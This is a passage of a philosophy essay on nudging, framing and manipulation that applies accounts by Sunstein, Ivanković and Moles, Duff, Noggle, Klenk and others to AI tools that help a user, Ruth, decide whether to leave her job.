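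She is right that "imposition" is too strong a word for many nudges. But a nudge is harder to escape if you can't tell it's there, and Ruth can't see the questions her AI might have asked instead. The form also shows that intending to influence people isn't always wrong, but the vendors already had a duty to report honestly. Ruth has no duty to resign or to stay, so the executive can't say he is only helping her do what she ought to do anyway.

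### Is leaving things alone any better?

Grill offers a better defense of nudging than the claim that it is inevitable. He concedes that designers can often avoid intended nudging. For example, a city could design a park for beauty and cost alone. A Zen garden might lead more people to meditate, and an open lawn might lead more people to play football, but the city needn't choose either for that reason. Grill, however, doesn't think it matters whether a nudge is intended. He sees nothing wrong with choosing a power station's warning sign because it will make people more careful, or yellow park bins because they reduce littering.

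Grill therefore replaces the argument from unavoidability with one from non-neutrality. No choice environment people have built is morally neutral, so leaving one alone also needs justifying, as Kniess argued about governments, at least if changing it would require no sacrifice. He thinks designers should prefer the environment that best serves their legitimate aims, unless some other moral issue is at stake.

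This argument doesn't depend on anything being inevitable, so the objections above don't affect it. But it does depend on which aims are legitimate, and Grill deliberately leaves that open. He says it may be a problem if an agent influences people with an aim that is not among its legitimate concerns. Litter is plainly a concern of whoever runs the park, but it is less clear that a software company should care whether Ruth is self-employed. The company does have reason to care whether she understands her pension, because she came to it for help with thinking. Grill's argument could therefore support changing the first question so that fewer people overlook their pensions, but it gives the executive much less support.

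The warning sign is also an easy case because it tells people about a danger. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges that inform from nudges that trigger mental shortcuts, and say that the ethical dispute is mostly about the second kind. The yellow bins are a better test, but they would override few people's considered wishes, because few people want to drop litter when they think about it.

Sunstein has a more sweeping reason for treating inaction as a choice. According to Koralus, he considers the distinction between acts and omissions "possibly incoherent". Without that distinction, an employer who leaves an old default in place nudges people in much the same way as one who designs a new default to steer them. Koralus replies that even if the distinction fails for individuals, any government that isn't totalitarian has to make it, because there are many things a liberal government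 has no right to stop. For such a government, letting a citizen join a foolish religion is different from enrolling him in it.

It's not clear how much of this carries over to a company. An AI that talks to millions of people about their private lives has some of the reach of a government, which is a reason for it not to try to change many of their opinions. But Ruth asked for its help, and people don't ask the government to help them choose a religion. If the AI noticed that she had misread her savings balance and said nothing, it would have let her down.

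Defenders also argue that if well-meaning people don't nudge, others will. Lichtenberg says that without public nudges, people still won't choose in a state of nature, because PepsiCo will put its largest cans of Mountain Dew at the front of the vending machine. Sunstein says on Verfassungsblog that governments don't need this defence, since they nudge anyway. But Lichtenberg's argument is more practical than Sunstein's, because it compares a nudge with what would happen without it.

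The comparison is favourable only if the nudger is more trustworthy than the competition. Carolyn works for a school system and gains nothing when a pupil eats an apple. An AI company has products to sell, so it may be more like PepsiCo. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* reports critics' worry that nudges are too inconspicuous for individuals or democracies to control, which is at least as serious when a company does the nudging.

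A counter-nudge can also miss the people it should help. Suppose advertisements by franchise companies persuade eight people in a hundred to open shops. If an AI that leans towards caution dissuades eight people in a hundred, the number opening shops returns to its original level. But five of the people the AI dissuades may have had sound plans and never seen an advertisement. The AI would do better to ask where people got their figures, which might help those whom the advertisements misled and would have little effect on the others.

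### Parents and teachers

Lichtenberg argues that nudging is permissible because it is inevitable. She reasons that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. This widely accepted principle means that Carolyn has no duty to avoid influencing her pupils altogether, so presumably at least one of the layouts open to her is permissible. But we can't infer which from the principle, just as we can't infer that a father may feed his daughter only crisps because he has to feed her something.

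The same is true of influence on what people believe. *Choice Architecture* counts parents who explain educational options to a teenager as choice architects, and they can hardly avoid affecting what she wants. It would still be wrong for them to indoctrinate her, that is, to try to make her hold a belief whatever reasons she later encounters. If unavoidable influence justified deliberate influence in general, it would justify indoctrination too.

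Lichtenberg opposes the death penalty, but when she teaches it she presents the arguments, objections and replies without telling students her view. In the 1980s, she invited a lawyer who told her class the story of one man he was defending against a death sentence. He didn't moralise, and many students rushed up afterwards to ask how they could do the same work. Her careful arguments had never seemed to move them as much. Lichtenberg thinks it is appropriate to show students what it is like to face execution, but says that a full and fair treatment would also have to consider murder victims and their families. Any material she chose would have influenced her students, but she evidently didn't see that as a reason to choose whatever would turn them against the death penalty.

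Sunstein also says that any educational system is full of nudges. Yet he wants choice architects to aspire to neutrality among religions, between men and women, and across political views. If the inevitability of influence made it acceptable to steer people, a school would have no reason to avoid steering students toward a particular religion.

A defender could fairly reply that indoctrination is much harder to shake off than a nudge, so the comparison doesn't show that nudging adults is wrong. Parents also deliberately steer their children, for example towards honesty and brushing their teeth, and we don't usually object. But parents are justified because they are responsible for the child, who can't yet look after her own interests. The company can't say this about Ruth, so it would need some other justification, such as her consent.

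### What the argument can still do

The inevitability argument does defeat one kind of objection. Ruth can't complain merely that the AI's first question influenced her, because another question might have done so too, and she would presumably have had the same complaint about a friend. She also can't demand a conversation with no frame. On Verfassungsblog, Sunstein sometimes claims little more than this. He accepts that we can object to particular nudges and to the goals behind them, and that governments have to justify their nudges. One of his examples is a country that presumes voters support the incumbent unless they indicate otherwise. The need for some rule about people who express no preference doesn't make this one acceptable.

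A designer can't use the argument to decide which way to steer. The executive who wants people to keep steady jobs and the managers who think self-employment makes people happier all had to put some question first, and each side believes it is doing users good. If inevitability justified one side's choice, it would justify the other's equally, so each side needs a further reason to prefer its own question. An essay at Cato Unbound makes a related complaint about Thaler and Sunstein's advice to stop asking whether to be paternalistic and ask how to choose among the options. People tend to accept a question as it is put to them, and this one leaves out the option of not steering. Not steering is easiest for a designer who doesn't know what effect each question will have.

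## Is a designer who can predict a frame's effect already steering?

Ivanković and Moles accept that nudging and paternalism are avoidable, but they make a narrower argument for inevitability that applies to designers who can reliably predict the effects of each arrangement.

### Carolyn, James and Bill

In their version of the cafeteria, Carolyn manages a single site and has a fairly good idea of what people will eat under every layout open to her, including the one she would leave in place if she did nothing. A customer who has read about visual cues in a magazine accuses her of manipulating him. She replies that she had to pick some layout and would have known roughly where it would lead him whichever she picked. The argument behind her reply has five steps:

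1. Controlling a layout only takes the power to change it. Controlling its effects on people also takes knowledge of what those effects will be.
2. Carolyn has the power to change the layout, and she can predict the effects of every layout available.
3. She has to pick one, and leaving the existing one alone counts as picking it.
4. So she controls the effects whatever she does.
5. It therefore makes little moral difference whether she picks a layout that someone has modified or one that nobody has.

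The example of James supports the last step. Carolyn loses her job after a protest, and a skeleton staff who know nothing about behaviour happen to put the food in nearly the same order. James, her equally expert successor, sees the order's effect and happily leaves it alone. If the customer had a complaint against Carolyn, he seems to have the same one against James. Ivanković and Moles conclude that acting and leaving things alone are morally close when someone knows this much. They think the argument is even stronger for someone setting up a new cafeteria, who has no existing layout to leave alone.

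Naïve Bill has spent a week at Heuristics School and can predict the effects of only one arrangement. Ivanković and Moles think that if he tries it on his customers, they do have a legitimate complaint, because he could have avoided using what he had learned.

Carolyn, the expert, is judged less harshly than the beginner, which may seem odd, but she is also accountable for more. Suppose a dish with added iron would benefit most customers but could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a rare condition that causes iron to build up in the body. A manager who knows this is accountable for the harm if she puts the dish at the front, even though she doesn't want to hurt anyone. On Ivanković and Moles's view, she is just as accountable if her predecessor put it there and she leaves it. Carolyn is therefore accountable for the arrangement of the food rather than for the act of arranging it.

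One objection is that customers can resist the layout if they stop to think. Ivanković and Moles reply that nobody has the attention to reflect on every choice. They give the example of Jeff, a high school senior whose cafeteria has posters about how layouts influence people. He reads them for several days, then gets busy with exams and stops noticing them. This reply is weaker for a reflection aid, since Ruth has set aside time to think about this choice. But the AI's questions influence what she thinks about, so thinking harder may not free her from their influence.

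### Which way to steer

Ivanković and Moles say that their argument doesn't favour any direction. Suppose nobody has modified cafeteria A, and an expert could instead choose cafeteria B, which promotes healthy food that people would otherwise overlook. They claim only that being unmodified doesn't count in A's favour. The expert still has to weigh the reasons for each, and perhaps must use only reasons that customers could accept.

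A bank that knows exactly how each opening question affects applications for business loans meets their conditions as well as Carolyn does. If they are right, Ruth can object that the bank arranged its questions to sell loans, but not that it arranged them with the effects in mind.

Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices*, goes further by defending deliberate shaping against Hausman and Welch's charge that it imposes one person's will on another. She argues that because choice architects will contribute to people's choices anyway, they may consider what those choices are. She also argues that architects often have legitimate control over whether they contribute to someone else's behaviour, and that exercising this control does not objectionably replace the other person's judgement.

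This is plausible when people are deciding what to do with their own things. If a friend asks to borrow your car to drive to a casino, you can refuse because you don't want to help him gamble. You haven't taken over his decision, since he can still get a taxi. Similarly, a cafeteria manager might say she doesn't want to help sell doughnuts by putting them next to the till.

A company could use the same reasoning to refuse to help people resign, provided it told them so. It would be harder for the company to justify a hidden bias this way in a product that offers to help people think. A mapmaker can refuse to sell maps to poachers, but once she has sold Ruth a map, she shouldn't make the road to the shop look longer because she would prefer Ruth to stay at home. Similarly, the company may be free to choose what it contributes to, but it has offered to help Ruth think, and she is relying on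 that offer.

### Knowing and intending

Ivanković and Moles quote the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who wrote in 2021 that once behavioural science shows how choices are affected, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". Designers find it harder to claim that they didn't know what their choices would do, and they still have to choose an arrangement. Engelen and Nys (2024), in *Pushed for Being Better*, make a similar but more cautious point. They define nudging as deliberate and think we can avoid it, but add that once we know the effects of a choice environment, leaving it as it is becomes a decision with foreseeable consequences.

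Steering, as defined earlier, requires choosing a frame because of its effect, so a designer who only foresees the effect isn't steering. That designer can't claim ignorance of the effect, though.

Suppose Nora and Owen, designers at different companies, pick the same wording for a question about savings. Both know that 95 of 100 test users understand it and that it leads five more people in every hundred to stay in their jobs. Nora picks it because it is clear, and Owen picks it because he wants people to stay. Their users read the same words and make the same decisions, but Nora and Owen would respond differently if the evidence changed.

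| New evidence | Nora | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| The wording no longer leans either way. | Keeps it. | Loses his reason for using it. |
| It now leads five more people to resign. | Keeps it, as before. | Replaces it. |
| A more confusing wording keeps even more people in their jobs. | Ignores the new wording. | Switches to it. |
| An equally clear wording has no lean. | Has good reason to switch. | Keeps the old one. |

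The first and third rows match two conditions that Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* gives for acting in order to bring about a result. You would not act that way unless you wanted the result and believed your action might produce it, and you would switch to another action if it achieved the result much more efficiently. Duff also suggests asking whether you would regard your action as a failure if the result didn't occur. If nobody stayed in a job because of the question, Owen would think it had failed, but Nora would not, as long as people understood it.

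A designer can even welcome a frame's lean without steering. In Duff's example, Pat has annoyed her teacher all term. He fails her essay, knowing the grade will hurt her and rather hoping it will. If he fails it only because it deserves to fail, he doesn't intend to hurt her. He might be lying about his reasons, and so might a designer who says she cared only about clarity.

Mixed motives are harder to detect. Duff describes someone who returns a lost wallet to get a reward, but who would have returned it anyway because it belongs to somebody else. Similarly, a designer who wants both clarity and fewer resignations might keep her wording even if the lean disappeared. We would learn more by asking what she would do if the lean reversed. If she would then look for another wording, the lean was probably part of her reason for choosing the first one.

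### Does the difference matter?

Ivanković and Moles think reliable prediction makes the difference between intending and foreseeing less important, at least in cases like Carolyn's. They don't say how much less, but they doubt that the remaining difference affects whether a design is permissible. Part of their evidence is research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people often judge a harm that someone foresaw but didn't intend the same way they judge an intended one.

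That research supports them less than it seems to. As they note, people usually don't treat foreseen benefits as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* discusses the possibility that moral disapproval biases how we describe someone's intentions. Suppose a driver diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. We may be more inclined to say that he intended the death if he did it to save a rare wildflower than to save five people. If so, we are calling the death intended because we already think the act was wrong, and we can't then use that description to show that foreseeing is as bad as intending. In Ruth's case, people who thought she should open the shop might say that Nora meant to keep her at the freight company, while people who thought she should stay might call the same result a side effect.

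The difference matters to Ruth in practice because Owen, unlike Nora, will keep looking for wordings that steer people more strongly. This may not matter much in a cafeteria that someone arranges once and leaves for ten years. But an AI company revises its product all the time, so two companies that ask identical questions today could treat Ruth very differently by next spring.

Even so, Nora can't defend herself just by saying that she only foresaw the lean. The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits people to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. It doesn't permit every unintended harm, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people often misread it that way. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, whatever she intends, because the good has to be large enough to justify the harm. Plausible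 versions of the doctrine also require people to minimise the harm, and the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that they must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so.

Nora would have trouble defending her wording if another had no lean and 93 of 100 people understood it, because she would be changing five decisions in a hundred to help two more people understand a question. The doctrine is about harm, and it isn't obvious that staying in a job harms anyone. But some of the five may have had good reasons to leave, and she can't tell which. Knowing about the effect therefore doesn't make her someone who steers, but it does give her a duty to look for alternatives. A designer who had no idea of the effect might not have that duty.

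Someone can also try to steer without being able to predict the effect. Duff says that an unskilled darts player can't intend to hit the triple twenty and can only throw at the top of the board and hope. A manager who orders gloomier questions because of a theory he read on a flight is in much the same position. He may not control what users do, but he is trying to, and Ruth could reasonably object to that even if his theory is wrong.

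### When is an AI developer like Carolyn?

Ivanković and Moles mention AI only in a footnote, where they say that it might one day eliminate the role of choice architects. Applying their conditions to an AI developer therefore goes beyond their argument. But *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) does treat developers and interface designers as choice architects, and it says a model can act as one too by making an option sound more or less desirable.

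Suppose a developer can find out what its users later decide, and tells its model to start half of all conversations about resigning with what the user values and the other half with practical constraints. Six months later, 42 of every 100 users in the first group have resigned, compared with 40 in the second. The developer now knows the average effect of each instruction. It doesn't know how either would affect Ruth's decision, and the model will write her a question that nobody has tested.

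A developer who can't predict how Ruth will respond still resembles Carolyn, who can't predict what the disgruntled customer will eat. Ivanković and Moles require only that a designer can predict how a group will behave. They compare Carolyn to casino designers, who can arrange things so that most gamblers lose money but can't say whether a particular person will pull the lever.

The new wording matters more. The developer writes an instruction, which the model turns into thousands of different questions. If the average effect stays about the same across those questions, the developer can predict the effects of its instructions as Carolyn predicts the effects of her layouts, even though it has never seen most of them. But the average might change if the next version of the model follows the same instruction with much blunter questions, or if the product spreads to a country where losing a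 job also means losing health insurance. The developer's figure, however precise, would then no longer describe the product it sells.

Ivanković and Moles require Carolyn to understand enough to see, for example, that putting a vegan dish in the most prominent spot might annoy a community of meat eaters, and that it would sell better in the second most prominent one. They allow her occasional mistakes and don't require her to express her predictions in numbers. A developer could reach this standard by testing an instruction on several versions of its model and finding that they all leaned the same way.

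Deciding which options the developer has to know about is harder. Bill knows the effect of one arrangement, but an effect is a difference from something else. If he knows that his layout sells more fruit than the existing one, he also knows that the existing one sells less. He differs from Carolyn because he could pick another layout that he knows nothing about. An AI developer can always do this, because it can never test every possible instruction. Ivanković and Moles also describe Bridget, who can predict the effects of several techniques but not of her other options. They say that inevitability has a threshold and she doesn't meet it. Read strictly, this would mean that no AI developer ever resembles Carolyn.

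Oddly, on that reading the developer with two tested instructions could escape responsibility by switching to a third, chosen only because nobody had tested it. Its users would then face an unknown lean instead of a known difference of two in a hundred, which is hardly better for them. It makes more sense to count only the options the developer is seriously considering. Another of Ivanković and Moles's examples supports this. A prison warden has to either leave the walls red or paint them green, the only colour he has. He has good evidence that red makes inmates more aggressive and green calms them. Although he isn't a behavioural expert, he can't avoid choosing with those effects in mind. A developer with two tested versions and a launch on Monday is in a similar position.

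So a developer resembles Carolyn when it chooses between versions it has tested with much the same model and the same kinds of users. It resembles Bill if it finds one instruction that keeps people in their jobs and adds it to a product without considering how any alternative would affect them. A developer that has tested nothing is like Bill before Heuristics School, because it controls what the model asks but not what people do as a result.

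The developer may not need to know a frame's effects itself. Ivanković and Moles say that a senior official can meet their conditions by employing people who can predict the effects and follow her orders. If a model could reliably predict which of two questions would make users more cautious, its developer could get the same kind of knowledge by asking it. It's unclear whether models can do this for questions like Ruth's, but a developer that never asked couldn't use a lack of experts to excuse its ignorance.

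### Is it an excuse not to measure?

Since their conditions depend on knowledge, a developer might think that it is safer not to know. It could decide never to find out whether its users resign. Ivanković and Moles consider a similar proposal, which is to keep behavioural experts out of jobs where they would arrange other people's choices. They accept that this could work in some cases, but they think it would get harder as expertise spread. They also cite Grill's point that a rule against considering behavioural effects would be difficult to monitor. (They discuss random layouts as another way out.)

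A developer may have good reasons not to measure whether a frame changes how many people resign. Finding out would mean tracking their private lives, and a company without the data can't tune its product to change the resignation rate. A small company may also have too few users to learn much. A developer would need about 9,500 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40 and 42 resignations in 100, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A start-up with 2,000 users therefore couldn't have reliably detected that difference, but a company with millions of users would need another reason not to measure, such as privacy.

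Not knowing is also a weaker excuse when the developer already suspects a problem. If a cafeteria manager hears that a dish might be dangerous to some customers and refuses to check, we blame her for any harm that follows, even though she didn't know. The stakes are usually lower with an opening question. But a developer whose testers keep reporting that the AI talks people out of things has been warned, and declining to investigate would be a decision about its users too.

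A product can also lean towards one decision when the company doesn't measure decisions but measures something related to them. Suppose 20% of users who have made up their minds come back the following month, compared with 60% of those who are still undecided. A developer that keeps whichever opening question brings back the most users will tend to keep questions that leave people undecided. Because Ruth stays at the freight company while she is undecided, the AI could end up favouring her old job even if the developer never looked at resignations.

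## When does framing become manipulation?

A company's software might keep Ruth undecided about leaving the freight company because undecided users come back more often. The company could deny manipulating her on the grounds that it told her no lies, left both options open and never wanted her to stay. Ruth might still feel used when she found out. Who is right depends on what manipulation is, and the available accounts disagree about cases like hers.

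### Influence that goes around reason

The common bypassing-reason account holds that an influence manipulates someone when it works without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. The clearest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) is subliminal advertising. If it worked as well as people imagine, a hidden message would make you buy a Coke without your ever considering whether you wanted one.

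Taken literally, this account counts almost nothing that people do to each other as manipulation. Guilt trips, flattery and nagging all work on people who are still thinking. Ruth, too, would keep weighing reasons in either of the two conversations in the table. We could loosen the account to include any non-rational influence on someone's thinking, but then it covers too much. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to make an impression, though one day's clothes are little evidence of how he works. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets can put people off smoking without telling them anything new. Few of us would call either manipulation.

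Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, seeks a middle position. He counts an influence on people as manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". Without the word "sufficiently", he says, the definition would include a good friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. The word limits the definition to cases in which someone has tricked people or denied them a fair chance to decide for themselves. A justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the sign of such a case. On this view, manipulation comes in degrees and must be intentional.

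Sunstein applies the definition to two frames. In the first, officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they take some precaution, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He accepts that any description of a risk needs a frame, but thinks this one can count as mildly manipulative. He is more lenient about the second, a campaign that tells households what they will lose by wasting energy, because people can still work out the overall effects.

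Both verdicts seem reasonable, but it is hard to see how a designer could have derived them from the definition. People can also work out the overall effects of a tripled risk if someone gives them the starting figure. The difference seems to be that the officials left that figure out. The definition may also be too narrow. Barnhill (2016) questions it in a commentary, and Sunstein credits her with the point that some responses, such as an immediate liking for a food or a person, don't call for deliberation. Someone could presumably manipulate those responses too.

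In his more recent wording, given in the Social Science Research Council's *Defining Manipulation* (2025), manipulation does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition depends less on how much the person thinks and more on how the influencer treats them. But we still need to know which frames are disrespectful.

### Why the account needs another condition

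Frames often influence people partly through processes other than weighing reasons. Ruth may feel better about the shop after hearing that 60 of 100 businesses still trade than after hearing that 40 have closed, although she could derive either figure from the other. If every such influence is manipulation, and some framing is unavoidable, then everyone who presents a decision manipulates somebody, and the word no longer distinguishes a crooked lender from an honest careers adviser. To avoid this, the bypassing-reason account needs a further condition. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, agrees that non-rational processes inevitably affect our reasoning, and concludes that a nudge isn't suspicious merely because it influences us through them.

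Some defenders of nudging argue that deliberate framing can't be manipulative because some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but when he spots a rival for the same job, he bumps the rival out of the door just as it closes. The crowd makes some bumping inevitable, but it doesn't excuse that bump. A good account of manipulation should similarly distinguish manipulative framing from framing that can't be avoided.

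### What might the condition be?

Framing might become manipulation when it is intended to exploit a weakness. In 1978, the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A bank that quoted the 60 survivors because it knew that anxious people grab at reassuring numbers would meet this condition. A health department that relies on pictures on cigarette packets because they move people more than statistics do would arguably meet it too, which suggests that the condition is too broad. It may also be too narrow. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them without consciously intending to.

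Software makes the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations of a platform's design and keeps those that increase purchases or time spent. The algorithm could easily settle on a design we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

Concealment doesn't depend on intention in quite the same way. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core hidden influence. Elsewhere, they describe it as influence that people aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This fits framing well, because Ruth sees one version of the conversation and can't easily find out about the others. Telling her would end the concealment, whether or not it weakened the frame.

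But Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that plenty of manipulation is out in the open. A teenager who nags her father for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the reason for it. Some hidden influences also seem harmless. Gingerich describes a hospital with attractive, easily found stairs, designed to get people to walk more. Visitors can't readily tell that the layout is a health policy, and few would feel betrayed if they learned that it was. Susser and colleagues could reply that the stairs don't exploit anything, since their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits people's vulnerabilities as decision-makers. That account is better, but it needs a way to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary habit, such as taking the stairs you see first.

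Klenk himself thinks manipulators are careless. They want a method that works and don't care whether it shows the other person any reason to do what they want. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that this view concerns a design's function, so a website could be manipulative even if nobody intended the result. A companion post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, extends the approach to recommender systems and generative AI, where the function is whatever the system optimises for. The view therefore fits the algorithm much better than Rudinow's.

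Klenk's condition has trouble with a café owner who puts flowers on the tables because customers then stay for a second coffee. She has never asked herself whether the flowers reveal a reason to drink more coffee, but she doesn't seem to be a manipulator. Or suppose Ruth's employer pays for a careers service that carefully and accurately explains genuine reasons for her to stay, but leaves out every reason to go. The service isn't indifferent to whether she sees reasons to stay, yet it still seems manipulative if she thinks it is helping her weigh both sides. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a similar case, in which a property company gets tenants to concentrate on the monthly price and overlook very high costs for electricity, water and repairs. We could repair Klenk's condition by requiring the influencer to care whether people see the important reasons on every side.

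Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation by the state of mind the influencer tries to produce. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. Manipulators try to make people fall short of these ideals, as the manipulators understand them. The account fits emphasis framing well. A lender who thinks Ruth ought to worry about the 40 closures but talks only about the survivors is trying to misdirect her attention, even though he says nothing false.

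But sincere people pass this test too easily. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, imagines a surgeon whose patient may refuse an operation for throat cancer. She suspects that he will worry too much about the feeding tube he would need afterwards, so she considers telling him that four in five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still have it. By her own standards she would be correcting his attention, so on Noggle's 1996 account she wouldn't be manipulating him, however cunningly she chose her words. Some philosophers therefore use an objective standard of what counts as faulty. We might be able to apply one to the surgeon's case, but in Ruth's we would have to know how much a person ought to care about a pension.

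Noggle's *Mistake Account* (2025) defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against the person's own better judgement. The second kind is meant to explain nagging and peer pressure, which the older account struggled with because they needn't trick anyone. But a father whose daughter nags him for a phone might buy it because a quiet weekend is worth more to him than the money. He has arguably made no mistake, yet she has still manipulated him.

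A last candidate is how easily people can resist a frame. The bioethicist Yashar Saghai calls an influence "substantially noncontrolling" if the person could easily avoid going along with it when she doesn't want to. He uses this idea to define nudges, but it also suggests testing for manipulation by whether a frame is hard to resist. According to Saghai, people need to be able to notice the pull and inhibit it. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff add that people first have to know they are being nudged, and report doubts about whether those with limited powers of reasoning can resist as effortlessly as the definition requires.

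How hard an influence is to resist matters a good deal to how worried we should be about it, but doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. A clumsy guilt trip is manipulative even when it is easy to ignore. If the AI showed Ruth an arithmetic slip that halved her savings, she would find the error almost impossible to ignore, yet the AI would be helping her by pointing it out.

### Frames can give reasons

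All of these accounts look different if a frame is itself a reason. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued that it often is, because a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent sentences can be evidence. People are more inclined to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a sensible listener who hears "half empty" can infer that the glass was probably full before, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

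Here is how that might work for Ruth. Suppose that advisers who think a business plan is sound quote the survival figure 80% of the time, and that advisers who think it unsound do so 40% of the time. Ruth knows this, and before the conversation she thinks it equally likely that her adviser approves or disapproves. When he says that 60 of 100 businesses survive, the probability that he approves rises to

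0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3.

If he had said that 40 of 100 close, it would have fallen to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or one quarter. The wording influenced her by engaging her ability to weigh reasons, the opposite of what the bypassing-reason account describes.

There is evidence that people draw such inferences. *Choice architecture 2.0* (Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox, 2017) describes a field study in which about a third of the employees who kept a default pension plan said they took it for the recommended one. In another study, employers offered staff the choice of saving now or committing to save later, and total savings fell. The staff apparently concluded that saving couldn't be very urgent if their employer was happy for them to wait. A follow-up laboratory experiment supported this explanation. People also consider where a default or suggestion comes from. Defaults set by people they distrust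 can fail or backfire, and a low suggested donation reduced donations less when the researchers explained that they had picked the number at random.

Information leakage probably doesn't explain every framing effect. In the disease problem, for instance, an experimenter wrote both versions, so it is less obvious what someone could learn from the wording. But because frames can leak information, we can't assume that a person who responds to one is being irrational.

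An AI's frame is harder to interpret, because often nobody chose it. Several things could explain why a model told Ruth about the survivors:

- Language models learn from human writing. If people tend to quote survival rates when they think the odds are good, a model may have picked up the habit, and its wording might then carry a little information about businesses like hers.
- The model may be following Ruth's own wording. Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which advice became gloomier when the prompt gave the chance of failure, show that this can happen. She would then learn nothing except how she had put the question.
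- Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second attempt might have led with the closures.
- The developer may have trained the model to sound encouraging with everyone.

If the model always quotes the survival figure, it will do so whether or not the plan is sound, so Ruth should still think the chances are even. If she interprets the figure as she would from a human adviser, she will raise her estimate to two thirds, which would be reasonable if the model's choice of figure depended on whether the plan was sound.

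This gives Ruth a better complaint against a designer who steers. When an adviser who has studied her figures asks about the pension first, she can reasonably infer that the pension is the weak point in her plan. A designer who wrote that question months earlier to keep people in their jobs sends her the same signal without having seen her figures. She is still reasoning, but from false evidence, so the influence is closer to deception than to bypassing her reason.

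The philosopher Neil Levy defends nudges more generally. According to Parmer, Levy argues that nudges work through psychological mechanisms that are themselves reasoning mechanisms. A nudge draws our attention to a consideration and disposes us to give it the weight it deserves as a reason. On this view, asking Ruth about her pension could help her reason well, because the pension matters and she may have forgotten it.

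Parmer objects that people can make bad reasons salient as well as good ones. A tobacco company, for example, can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke. Levy replies that in such cases the mechanism misfires, but Parmer thinks we can't judge this reply until we know more about what the mechanisms are and what would count as misfiring. Parmer is otherwise sympathetic, and argues that many of our mental shortcuts are good rules for reasoning.

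His main worry is that a manipulator can make use of good reasoning. One of his examples of a shortcut is to do nothing if you can't make an informed decision with the information you have, which is often wise. But a designer who wanted Ruth to stay in her job could have the AI raise one genuine uncertainty after another, about rents, suppliers and interest rates, until she concluded that she didn't know enough to choose and stayed where she was. Levy's argument therefore shows at most that frames needn't bypass reason. A designer who relies on Ruth's good sense to get what he wants could still be manipulating her.

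### Four versions of Ruth's conversation

Different accounts give different verdicts on the same conversation. The designers Nora and Owen ask about savings in identical words, Nora because users understand the question and Owen because it keeps people in their jobs. Owen sincerely believes that people undervalue security. A third product automatically tunes itself to bring users back. It does this by keeping them undecided, which nobody at the company has noticed. A fourth product says openly that it wants Ruth to stay, and whenever she mentions the shop, it scolds her by asking how she would face her family if the shop failed. The company considers this guilt unwarranted but effective.

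| Does it manipulate Ruth if manipulation is … | Nora's question | Owen's question | Self-tuning product | Scolding product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bypassing reason, taken literally? | No | No | No | No |
| intentionally engaging too little reflection? | No | Borderline | No, because nobody intends it | Probably |
| intentionally playing on a weakness? | No | Yes, if he relies on one | No, because nobody intends it | Yes |
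| hidden influence that exploits a vulnerability? | Probably not | Yes, if it exploits one | Probably | No |
| indifference to whether she sees reasons? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| trying to cause a state the influencer thinks faulty? | No | No | No | Yes |
| inducing a mistake? | If she overrates savings as a result | If she overrates savings as a result | If she should have decided | Yes, if the guilt sways her |
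| influence that is hard to resist? | If she can't notice the pull | If she can't notice the pull | If she can't notice the pull | No, if she can shrug it off |

Owen counts as indifferent because he would switch to a more confusing question if it kept more people in their jobs. Under the tests that look only at what happens to Ruth, his question and Nora's must get the same verdict because they have the same wording and effects. Those tests are useful for deciding whether to change a question, but they can't explain why Ruth would resent Owen more.

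The self-tuning product is the hardest case. It seems wrong to say that a company can avoid manipulating people by letting software find the technique, but the software has no view about Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the option of tracing the manipulation to a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent it, which seems the most sensible answer. The company chose to reward return visits and never checked whether people came back because the product had helped them think.

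For reflection aids, then, indifference is the best single test of manipulation, provided that it includes indifference to reasons on the other side. The café's flowers are less of a problem for this test here, because customers don't rely on a café to help them decide how much coffee to drink, whereas Ruth relies on the AI to help her see her reasons. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan has suggested that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of a relationship, and a café's relationship with its customers has different terms from an adviser's with Ruth. Concealment still matters because it makes indifference worse by preventing Ruth from correcting for it.

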